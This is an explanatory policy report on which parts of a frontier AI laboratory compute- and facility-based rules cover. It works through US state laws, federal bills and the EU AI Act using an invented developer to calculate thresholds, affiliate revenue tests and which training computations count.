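# Which parts of a frontier AI laboratory do compute-based and facility-based rules cover?

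## What can an AI rule attach to, and what does a frontier laboratory consist of?

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Governments that want to regulate these companies must decide which of them, and which parts of them, a law covers. Compute-based rules apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Facility-based rules apply to a kind of place, such as a data centre above a given size.

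Compute-based and facility-based rules both depend on a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone above a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which has its own threshold, in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with another threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

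A laboratory has no boundary as precise as the one a numerical threshold gives a rule. It owns some buildings and rents space in others, it may control several companies and hire others as contractors, and its model can be in many places at once.

### Training, inference and how to count them

An AI model today consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, so a copy on a disk in another country matters as much as the original.

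Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training comes first and uses the most compute, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, and it happens whether the developer offers the model to customers or keeps it for use inside the company.

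Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

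The two units look similar when written, and Executive Order 14110 used both. It required reports on models trained with more than a set total number of operations and, separately, on clusters above a set speed. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. The second rule applied to possessing a cluster, even one that had never trained a model.

One answer from a chatbot uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training used, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people. According to the same law-journal article, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude over time.

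### Five things a rule can attach to

Legislators have at least five candidates, and existing law offers an example of each.

- A model: the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.
- A company: US law puts banks with $250 billion or more in total assets under heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve.
- A cluster: Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters above a set speed.
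- A site: the US Clean Air Act requires a permit for a chemical plant that emits, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant.
- An activity: the same executive order required companies to give notice of ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations.

The bank and chemical-plant examples come from Bommasani and colleagues, who sort thresholds differently, by what the legislator measures. This can be a property of the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model, the model's performance, or its effect on the public. Training compute and factory emissions both count as costs in this scheme. The scheme is useful for choosing a measure, but it doesn't settle what the rule then covers. Depending on how it is drafted, a rule triggered by 10^26 FLOP of training compute can cover either the model or the company that trained it, including everything else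 the company does.

Clusters and sites also don't always correspond one to one. One building can hold several clusters with several owners. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can now make several data centres work together on training, and that this has reduced many projects' dependence on large, centralised infrastructure.

### The trigger and the duty

A coverage trigger is the fact that brings a developer, model or place under a rule. The duty is what the rule then requires. People often conflate the two, which causes much confusion about which premises a law "covers".

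In the AI Act, for example, the trigger is the total compute used to train a model, set at 10^25 FLOP. The resulting duties, as Heim and Koessler list them, include notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure. A compute threshold can therefore govern the security of buildings, including buildings where no training took place. Suppose a developer trains a model in one data centre and copies the weights to a second, from which it serves customers. The second site contributed nothing to the 10^25 FLOP, but on an ordinary reading its machines are part of the model's physical infrastructure because the model runs there.

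A duty can also involve less of the laboratory than its trigger does. The same model triggers a duty to notify the Commission, which the legal department can meet by sending a letter, without any official having to visit the data centre.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of inference, surveys the existing threshold regimes and concludes that all of them are triggered by training compute and that none attaches an obligation to inference. This fits the triggers in the laws above, but it seems too strong as a claim about duties, because a serious incident of the kind that European developers must report will often happen while somebody is running the model. Some of the Act's duties therefore concern what happens during inference, even though inference does not bring a model under the Act.

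### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler made the early case for compute thresholds at length. Part of it concerns timing: a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The standard estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out, is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each piece of text) and T is the number of tokens, or word-pieces, that it processes in training. A model with one trillion active parameters and about 16.7 trillion tokens of training text comes to 10^26 FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so it can know that a rule will apply before it has used a day of chip time.

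Other measures become available later. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate a model before it exists or count its users before its release. This limits what a law can require. A duty about handling training data, for example, is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied.

For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up the compute for three steps: the model generates sample answers, a reference model processes the same answers, and the developer updates the weights. The first two steps take one forward pass each, meaning one run through the network without changing its weights. The update takes the full 6 × N per token. If a forward pass takes the customary 2 × N, the total is about 10 × N per sampled token. Generating the answers is inference by any technical definition, since the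 model is producing outputs, but it still belongs in the training total. A commonly used training method therefore includes inference.

The second argument is that training compute rises in step with hardware costs, so a high threshold covers rich developers and exempts universities and small firms without having to name either group. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. California's vetoed bill explicitly included $100 million in training costs in its threshold.

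Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. Researchers have measured regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's errors in predicting its data fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each link is weaker than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Whatever the cause, a legislator who sets a compute threshold cannot tell from it what a model will be able to do.

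Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want it to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, with the findings deciding which precautions the developer must take. The law-journal article takes much the same view. Most objections to compute as a measure of danger don't apply to this modest claim, because they are objections to using compute as more than an initial filter.

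The 2024 case for a compute threshold weakens over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms improve a language model as much every nine months as doubling its training compute would, so the most capable models under a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. The advice to count only pre-training is therefore the part of the 2024 case that has aged worst. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would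 take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but their direction agrees with Bengio and colleagues' account.

### An invented developer

Arguments about coverage are easier to follow with a definite company in view. Ostrand is an invented frontier developer with six parts.

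| Part | Relation to Ostrand | What happens there | Chips and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Its own offices | Research, management, legal work | No large cluster |
| Campus | Owned | Large training runs | 100,000 H100s, about 140 MW |
| Research cluster | Its own chips in a shared building | Experiments and smaller runs | 8,000 H100s, about 11 MW |
| Cloud capacity in two regions | Rented | Inference, and generating training data | Varies |
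| Subsidiary | A company it controls | Fine-tuning | No set amount |
| Testing firm | An outside company | Tests of Ostrand's models | No set amount |

Headquarters has almost no computing power, but the people who decide what to train work there. The subsidiary is an affiliate, the usual legal term for a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Ostrand does not control the testing firm, but the firm has access to the models, perhaps before anyone else outside Ostrand.

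The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, is no longer the newest chip, but it is a good yardstick because its figures are public. NVIDIA's specification lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, a 16-bit number format that suits AI work. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the same figure, with an asterisk to show that it assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up the chip only when a model's weights contain zeros in a certain pattern. NVIDIA (2022), in a technical post that accompanied the launch, states that sparsity doubles the chip's standard speed. The speed for ordinary training is therefore about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP/s, and using the headline figure would make the campus seem twice as fast as it is.

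A site's power figure also depends on what is counted. A single H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the campus's chips alone would draw up to 70 MW. But chips sit in servers with processors, memory and fans, and NVIDIA rates its own eight-chip server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. The campus would need 12,500 of those servers, drawing up to 127.5 MW, and the research cluster would need 1,000, drawing up to 10.2 MW. Assuming that cooling and other overheads add a tenth, the totals are about 140 and 11 MW, though real buildings differ. Under a rule based on megawatts, the same campus could therefore count as 70, 127.5 or about 140 MW, depending on whether the drafters included only the chips, the full servers or the whole facility.

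For training compute the basic sum is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Heim and Koessler's A100 example leaves it out for simplicity. Ostrand's utilisation is 40%, which is also an assumption. The campus therefore performs 100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19, FLOP every second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The research cluster, with 8,000 chips, takes about a year. To reach the European figure of 10^25 FLOP, the campus takes just under three days and the research cluster a little over five weeks.

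These results depend on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the campus needs 39 days to reach the threshold, and at 50% it needs 23. According to both Heim and Koessler and the law-journal article, there was no known agreed standard for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for the campus, where a 90-day run comes to roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, too far over the threshold for any reasonable method to put it under.

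The research cluster performs very slightly less than 10^26 FLOP in 365 days at 40% utilisation, and slightly more at 41%. Hardly anyone would train one model there for a year, since even large pre-training runs take weeks or months, so the cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP only if somebody added separate jobs together. But it can easily end up holding a model whose training has already passed that threshold, for instance when Ostrand's researchers copy the campus's weights across to experiment on them.

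The sum is harder to check from outside than to calculate. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of training compute is that a third party, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. Ostrand has such a company for its two cloud regions but not for the campus, which it owns. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an outside check on training compute may require the ability to monitor the machines a developer uses. The month-long run that takes Ostrand past 10^26 FLOP happens at the campus, where only Ostrand keeps usage records.

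## Which companies, and which parts of a company, are covered?

When training at Ostrand's campus passes 10^26 FLOP, the legal duty falls on a legal person, in practice a company, because a data centre cannot owe one. Ostrand's group contains more than one company. The term for the company that owes the duty is "frontier developer" in US state laws and "provider" in the EU's AI Act. Most of the rules use training compute to determine which company is covered and money to determine how much it must do.

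### The state laws and the European presumption

Other states copied wording from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). The California Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions, reproduces them on its consultation page. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

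Because the definition includes the words "intends to use", Ostrand becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run that it plans to take past 10^26 FLOP, about four weeks before the campus reaches that total. A company that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP does not become one unless it later decides to go past 10^26.

The revenue test works by calendar year, so a developer whose sales rise sharply in spring stays out of the large tier until January. The test also counts revenue from all sources, so $500 million from products unrelated to AI has the same effect as $500 million from AI.

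New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader trigger. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary of August 2026, the act combined a similar training threshold with a $100 million floor on compute cost, and it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models and substituted California's language, so a company that distils someone else's frontier model into a small one no longer comes under the law on that ground. Mondaq, a legal-news site, reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

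The third state law is Illinois's SB 315. The Center for Data Innovation lists it as enacted and reports that its definition matches California's. A summary on Mondaq gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and a start date of 1 January 2027. From then on, a developer that counts as large in one of the three states will almost certainly count as large in all of them, and the remaining differences between the laws will mostly concern developers' duties.

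The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. None of the state definitions allows such a rebuttal. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

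European duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that pays a contractor to do all the training is still the provider. It is less clear whether the American phrase "has trained" covers a company that commissioned a model but did not run the training itself.

### The federal bills of July 2026

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would add federal triggers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with bipartisan cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors drew this stand-alone bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The broader draft set a minimum revenue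 even for an ordinary frontier developer, but the July bill does not. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists that minimum among the draft's departures from state law.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company of any size that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in gross revenues and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. It is "very large" if those revenues were more than $5 billion and that spending was at least $10 billion. The company must repeat the calculation on the first day of every month.

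According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would do all of this and also hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money and sold very little. California's law leaves such a company in the lower tier however much it spends. The FRONTIER Act would reach it once it had sold $50 million of anything in three years, an average of less than $17 million a year. But the bill requires sales as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $8 billion but had no product would stay in the bottom tier. The bill's definition of spending lists development, training,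 fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not inference, so the cost of serving customers may not count.

The FRONTIER Act also lacks California's phrase "intends to use". It covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, Ostrand's half-finished model is not yet a frontier model, and Ostrand cannot be said to have initiated the training of one until the run passes the threshold. The sponsors presumably want coverage to begin earlier, since otherwise the word "initiated" would have little effect.

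Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. Ostrand needs about 70 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Its model would be covered at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which brings the compute cost to $140 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, which brings it to $98 million. The bill gives no date for the "prevailing" price, so a model could conceivably drop out of coverage as rental prices fall.

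The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it operates the technology or a system that incorporates it, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company need not have trained a model itself, so a cloud company that sells access to Ostrand's model could meet all of these conditions. A developer that used its most powerful model only internally would not meet the conditions on third-party access and revenue.

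| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Compute trigger | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Large tier: over $500 million revenue in a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in a year |
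| EU AI Act | Model duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Over 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Over $100 million of compute | At least $500 million a year from the technology |

Neither bill had become law by mid-October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported then that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections. There has been no known committee action on the FRONTIER Act since. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The outcome could affect all three state laws, which the Office of Rep. Trahan names as targets of the clause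 that would bar states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects.

### Affiliates add to the size, but who carries the duty?

SB 53 uses the usual definition of an affiliate and includes control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The term is used in the definition of a large frontier developer, where affiliates' revenue counts toward the developer's total. An affiliate takes on no duty merely by being an affiliate, because the duty falls on the company that trained the model.

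In this invented example, Ostrand earned $2.6 billion last year and $4.8 billion over the past 36 months, nearly all of it from selling access to its models. It spent $11 billion on AI development over the same 36 months. Its directly owned subsidiary earned $200 million last year and $400 million over the 36 months. California would count the combined $2.8 billion for last year and place Ostrand in the large tier. Ostrand would be in that tier even without the subsidiary.

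Affiliate revenue matters more in a conglomerate. Suppose a manufacturer with $40 billion in yearly sales sets up an AI laboratory. If the laboratory is a division and not a separate legal entity, the manufacturer itself is the frontier developer. The AI rules still have no practical effect on its factories, because the main duties concern frontier models. The safety framework in the FRONTIER Act, for example, has to apply to "each frontier model of such developer". If the laboratory is a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary is the frontier developer and the parent is not. In California, the parent's sales would still put the laboratory in the large tier before it had sold anything. The parent, as owner, might then pay for compliance even though the duties fall on the subsidiary.

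Joint ventures are harder to classify because their status depends on control, which is not defined in SB 53 or the two bills. Suppose Ostrand and a chip manufacturer each own half of a new company that trains a frontier model. The new company is itself a frontier developer. If each parent controls it, both parents' revenues count and it is immediately classed as large. If neither does, it starts with no revenue and belongs in the lower tier. A court would probably borrow a test from company or securities law, where control usually means the power to direct a company's management, but that test is also hard to apply to two equal owners who must agree on everything. Large minority investments raise the same problem.

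The FRONTIER Act might at least make it easier to find out who owns a large developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill would require large developers to disclose their beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately own them) as part of a public registry.

Many firms fine-tune another company's model instead of training one from scratch. SB 53 counts fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a lightly modified frontier model may well remain a frontier model. But a start-up that adds 10^23 FLOP to another company's model is not a frontier developer in California, because it has not itself used 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold and doesn't specify whose computing power. On the natural reading, the start-up isn't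 covered there either, though this is less certain.

California's protection for the start-up also opens a gap. Two sister companies could split the work on a model, with one using 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train it and the other using another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 on it. The affiliate rule doesn't close the gap because it adds up revenue, not compute. A judge might treat the companies as a single enterprise, or find that one of them intended the whole project from the start. The cleaner solution would be to add affiliates' compute together in the definition of a frontier developer.

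### Control "through an intermediary"

Read literally, the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers a company that Ostrand owns through a holding company but not one that it owns outright. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that "through such intermediary" is controlled by or under common control with the other. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control, and the AI Kill Switch Act's definition doesn't mention intermediaries.

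Ostrand's tier depends on whether its subsidiary counts. Together they had $5.2 billion in revenue over 36 months, above the $5 billion threshold, and Ostrand's spending is above $10 billion, so Ostrand is a very large frontier developer if the subsidiary is included. If it isn't, Ostrand has $4.8 billion in revenue and is only a large frontier developer, which would not need the continuous outside assessment. A group near the threshold would therefore have a reason to own its subsidiaries directly.

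Probably nobody intended this. The usual legal formula is "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and a drafter who shortened it could easily have cut the wrong half. The FRONTIER Act shows other signs of hurried editing. Its definitions are numbered, but later provisions refer to them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier model is paragraph (12), but the bill elsewhere calls it "subsection (l)", using the twelfth letter. The sponsors' summary mentions only affiliates and no intermediary.

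A court would have reasons to reject the literal reading, including the odd result it produces. The wording may also matter less in practice if "gross revenues" means the consolidated figure, which normally includes subsidiaries' sales, but the bill doesn't say whether it does. Still, a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day has a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading, and adding the words "directly or" to the bill would settle the question.

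### How the thresholds change

California officials cannot move the threshold themselves; the Legislature would have to amend the law. The California Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and send its recommendations to the Legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align with any federal definition as far as that suits the state law's purposes. It accepted public comments until June 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November (Ziosi et al., 2026), still lists which companies to cover among California's choices in putting SB 53 into practice.

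Regulators elsewhere have more power. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Act cites better algorithms and hardware as grounds for doing so. The AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest, requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to broaden or narrow the definitions of both the covered company and the covered technology every year, after considering factors including national security and the burden on small businesses.

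Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise any of them, with at least 180 days' notice, but could not lower them even if a review supported it. The bill requires the official to set each threshold so that it captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years.

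### Do the thresholds catch too many firms?

The argument for raising the thresholds is that a growing number of models exceed them. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation says Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. The center also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It argues that a rule meant for a handful of systems is therefore on course to cover a couple of hundred.

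Those figures are for models, but the duties fall on companies. One developer may release several models a year, so 200 models could come from a few dozen firms or fewer. The strictest state duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The projection is good evidence that 10^26 FLOP will no longer distinguish the most advanced models, but much weaker evidence that small companies will face heavy duties.

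The Center for Data Innovation also complains that the threshold covers too little, since distillation can produce a capable model with far less training compute. It proposes a federal definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would update regularly. That would fit the purpose of the laws better than compute does. But California's criteria favour a test that a company can apply before training and an outsider can check. A definition based on capability would be hard to apply before training, and perhaps also hard for an outsider to check.

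A sharper dispute began in October 2026 over a lower threshold. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, had published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework proposed covering companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Because a company could meet the financial test through spending alone, the rules would cover the well-funded laboratory with no product that the FRONTIER Act leaves in its bottom tier.

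A draft bill based on the framework then circulated in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject at the end of November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

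Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The published framework would exempt such a start-up until it met the revenue or spending test, but the leaked draft may not. Rijo, working from a copy he could not verify, reports that the draft has two tiers and counts anyone who has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier developer. The draft's $500 million revenue test is not part of that basic definition.

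The draft's treatment of fine-tuning also gives Sacks some support. According to Rijo, the draft's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, and its definition of a developer, unlike California's, does not require the person to have used that much compute. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open model might therefore qualify without doing a large training run itself. But "most of Silicon Valley" is still an overstatement, because the rule is about training and a company that only buys access to a model has trained nothing. California's wording would remove most of the problem for fine-tuners at any threshold.

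### Ostrand and its subsidiary

Ostrand is a large frontier developer in California now and will be one in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. If it sells its model in the EU, it is also a provider there, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which Ostrand would struggle to rebut at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The US trigger covers Ostrand as a company, so its headquarters, campus, research cluster and work on rented machines need no separate test. The trigger doesn't determine how far each duty extends into those places. The cloud company and the testing firm are outsiders under the state laws, because they didn't train the model and Ostrand doesn't control them.

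The FRONTIER Act would class Ostrand as very large on the sensible reading of "affiliate" and as large on the literal one. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover Ostrand if one of its models brought in at least $500 million a year. The bill counts revenue from "such technology", so if Ostrand's $2.6 billion in revenue came evenly from six models, or about $433 million each, it could argue that none of them met the test.

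The subsidiary, which does only modest fine-tuning, is not a frontier developer under the state laws. Its revenue counts toward Ostrand's total. Any duty concerning the fine-tuned model falls on Ostrand if the model is still Ostrand's, but the definitions don't specify whether it is when the subsidiary releases it under its own name. If Ostrand gave the subsidiary its own training run above 10^26 FLOP, the subsidiary would be a frontier developer from the first day of the run, and Ostrand's revenue would make it a large frontier developer.

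## Which computations count towards the threshold?

Building a frontier model involves a first training run, reinforcement learning, generating training data, abandoned attempts, small experiments and safety tests. Different teams often do these jobs on different machines. At Ostrand, the campus handles the large runs, the research cluster handles experiments, and rented cloud machines generate training data. A rule that counts all of these jobs covers all three, but if it counts only the first training run, it covers only the campus. The choice of which jobs to count can also determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

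### The American wording

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, have almost the same clause on which computations count. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the California text. Under that text, the total includes computation for the "original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The FRONTIER Act uses "substantial modification" instead of "material modifications".

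The bill defines "substantial modification" in a way that doesn't suit a counting rule. It means a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights uses almost no compute, yet a developer could train a finished model on several trillion more tokens of ordinary text without changing how anyone deploys it. This extra training is arguably neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, so on a literal reading it would count only if it belonged to the "original training run". The drafters probably wrote the definition for a different provision, which requires a developer to publish a new report when it changes a model. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications, and could address the problem in them. California doesn't define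 its own term, "material modifications", though the two adjectives mean much the same in ordinary English.

Both clauses list what the total "includes", a word that usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. A court could therefore either count or exclude computation used for synthetic data or failed runs.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU has much more detailed guidance in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how providers should count computations. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

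The annex builds on a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, which counts computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission derives from this a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing the weights.

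Providers need not include evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, in the total, so the tests run by Ostrand's outside firm add nothing to it. They can also leave out calculations that chips sometimes repeat to save memory, and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. This last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since a reward model's scores affect what the main model learns.

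The Commission counts fewer kinds of computation towards the lower threshold it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Under its indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. For this test, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

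### Estimating the total

Under the European Commission guidelines, a provider may use any estimation method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission expects the provider to document its assumptions, and the guidelines describe two common methods.

The hardware method is the calculation used earlier for Ostrand's campus. The architecture method calculates compute from the model's design. For a large dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, it gives the familiar estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, using the total parameter count in that formula would overstate the compute.

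One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 40% assumed for Ostrand, the same hours give about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference is well within the permitted margin. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips run faster in less precise formats, so a developer that switches to one may perform more FLOP in the same time.

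The provider should estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, since later training could take the total over the threshold.

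Counting a model's compute requires deciding when one model ends and another begins. Once the large pre-training run has started, the Commission treats everything that the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model as development of the same model. Fine-tuning that Ostrand's subsidiary does for Ostrand would therefore count towards Ostrand's total, even if it takes place after release. Two sister companies that split the work on a model would find it harder to stay under the threshold in the EU than in California.

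### When somebody else modifies the model

Under the European Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. An outside company that modified Ostrand's 3 × 10^26 FLOP model would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP to become the provider of the modified version.

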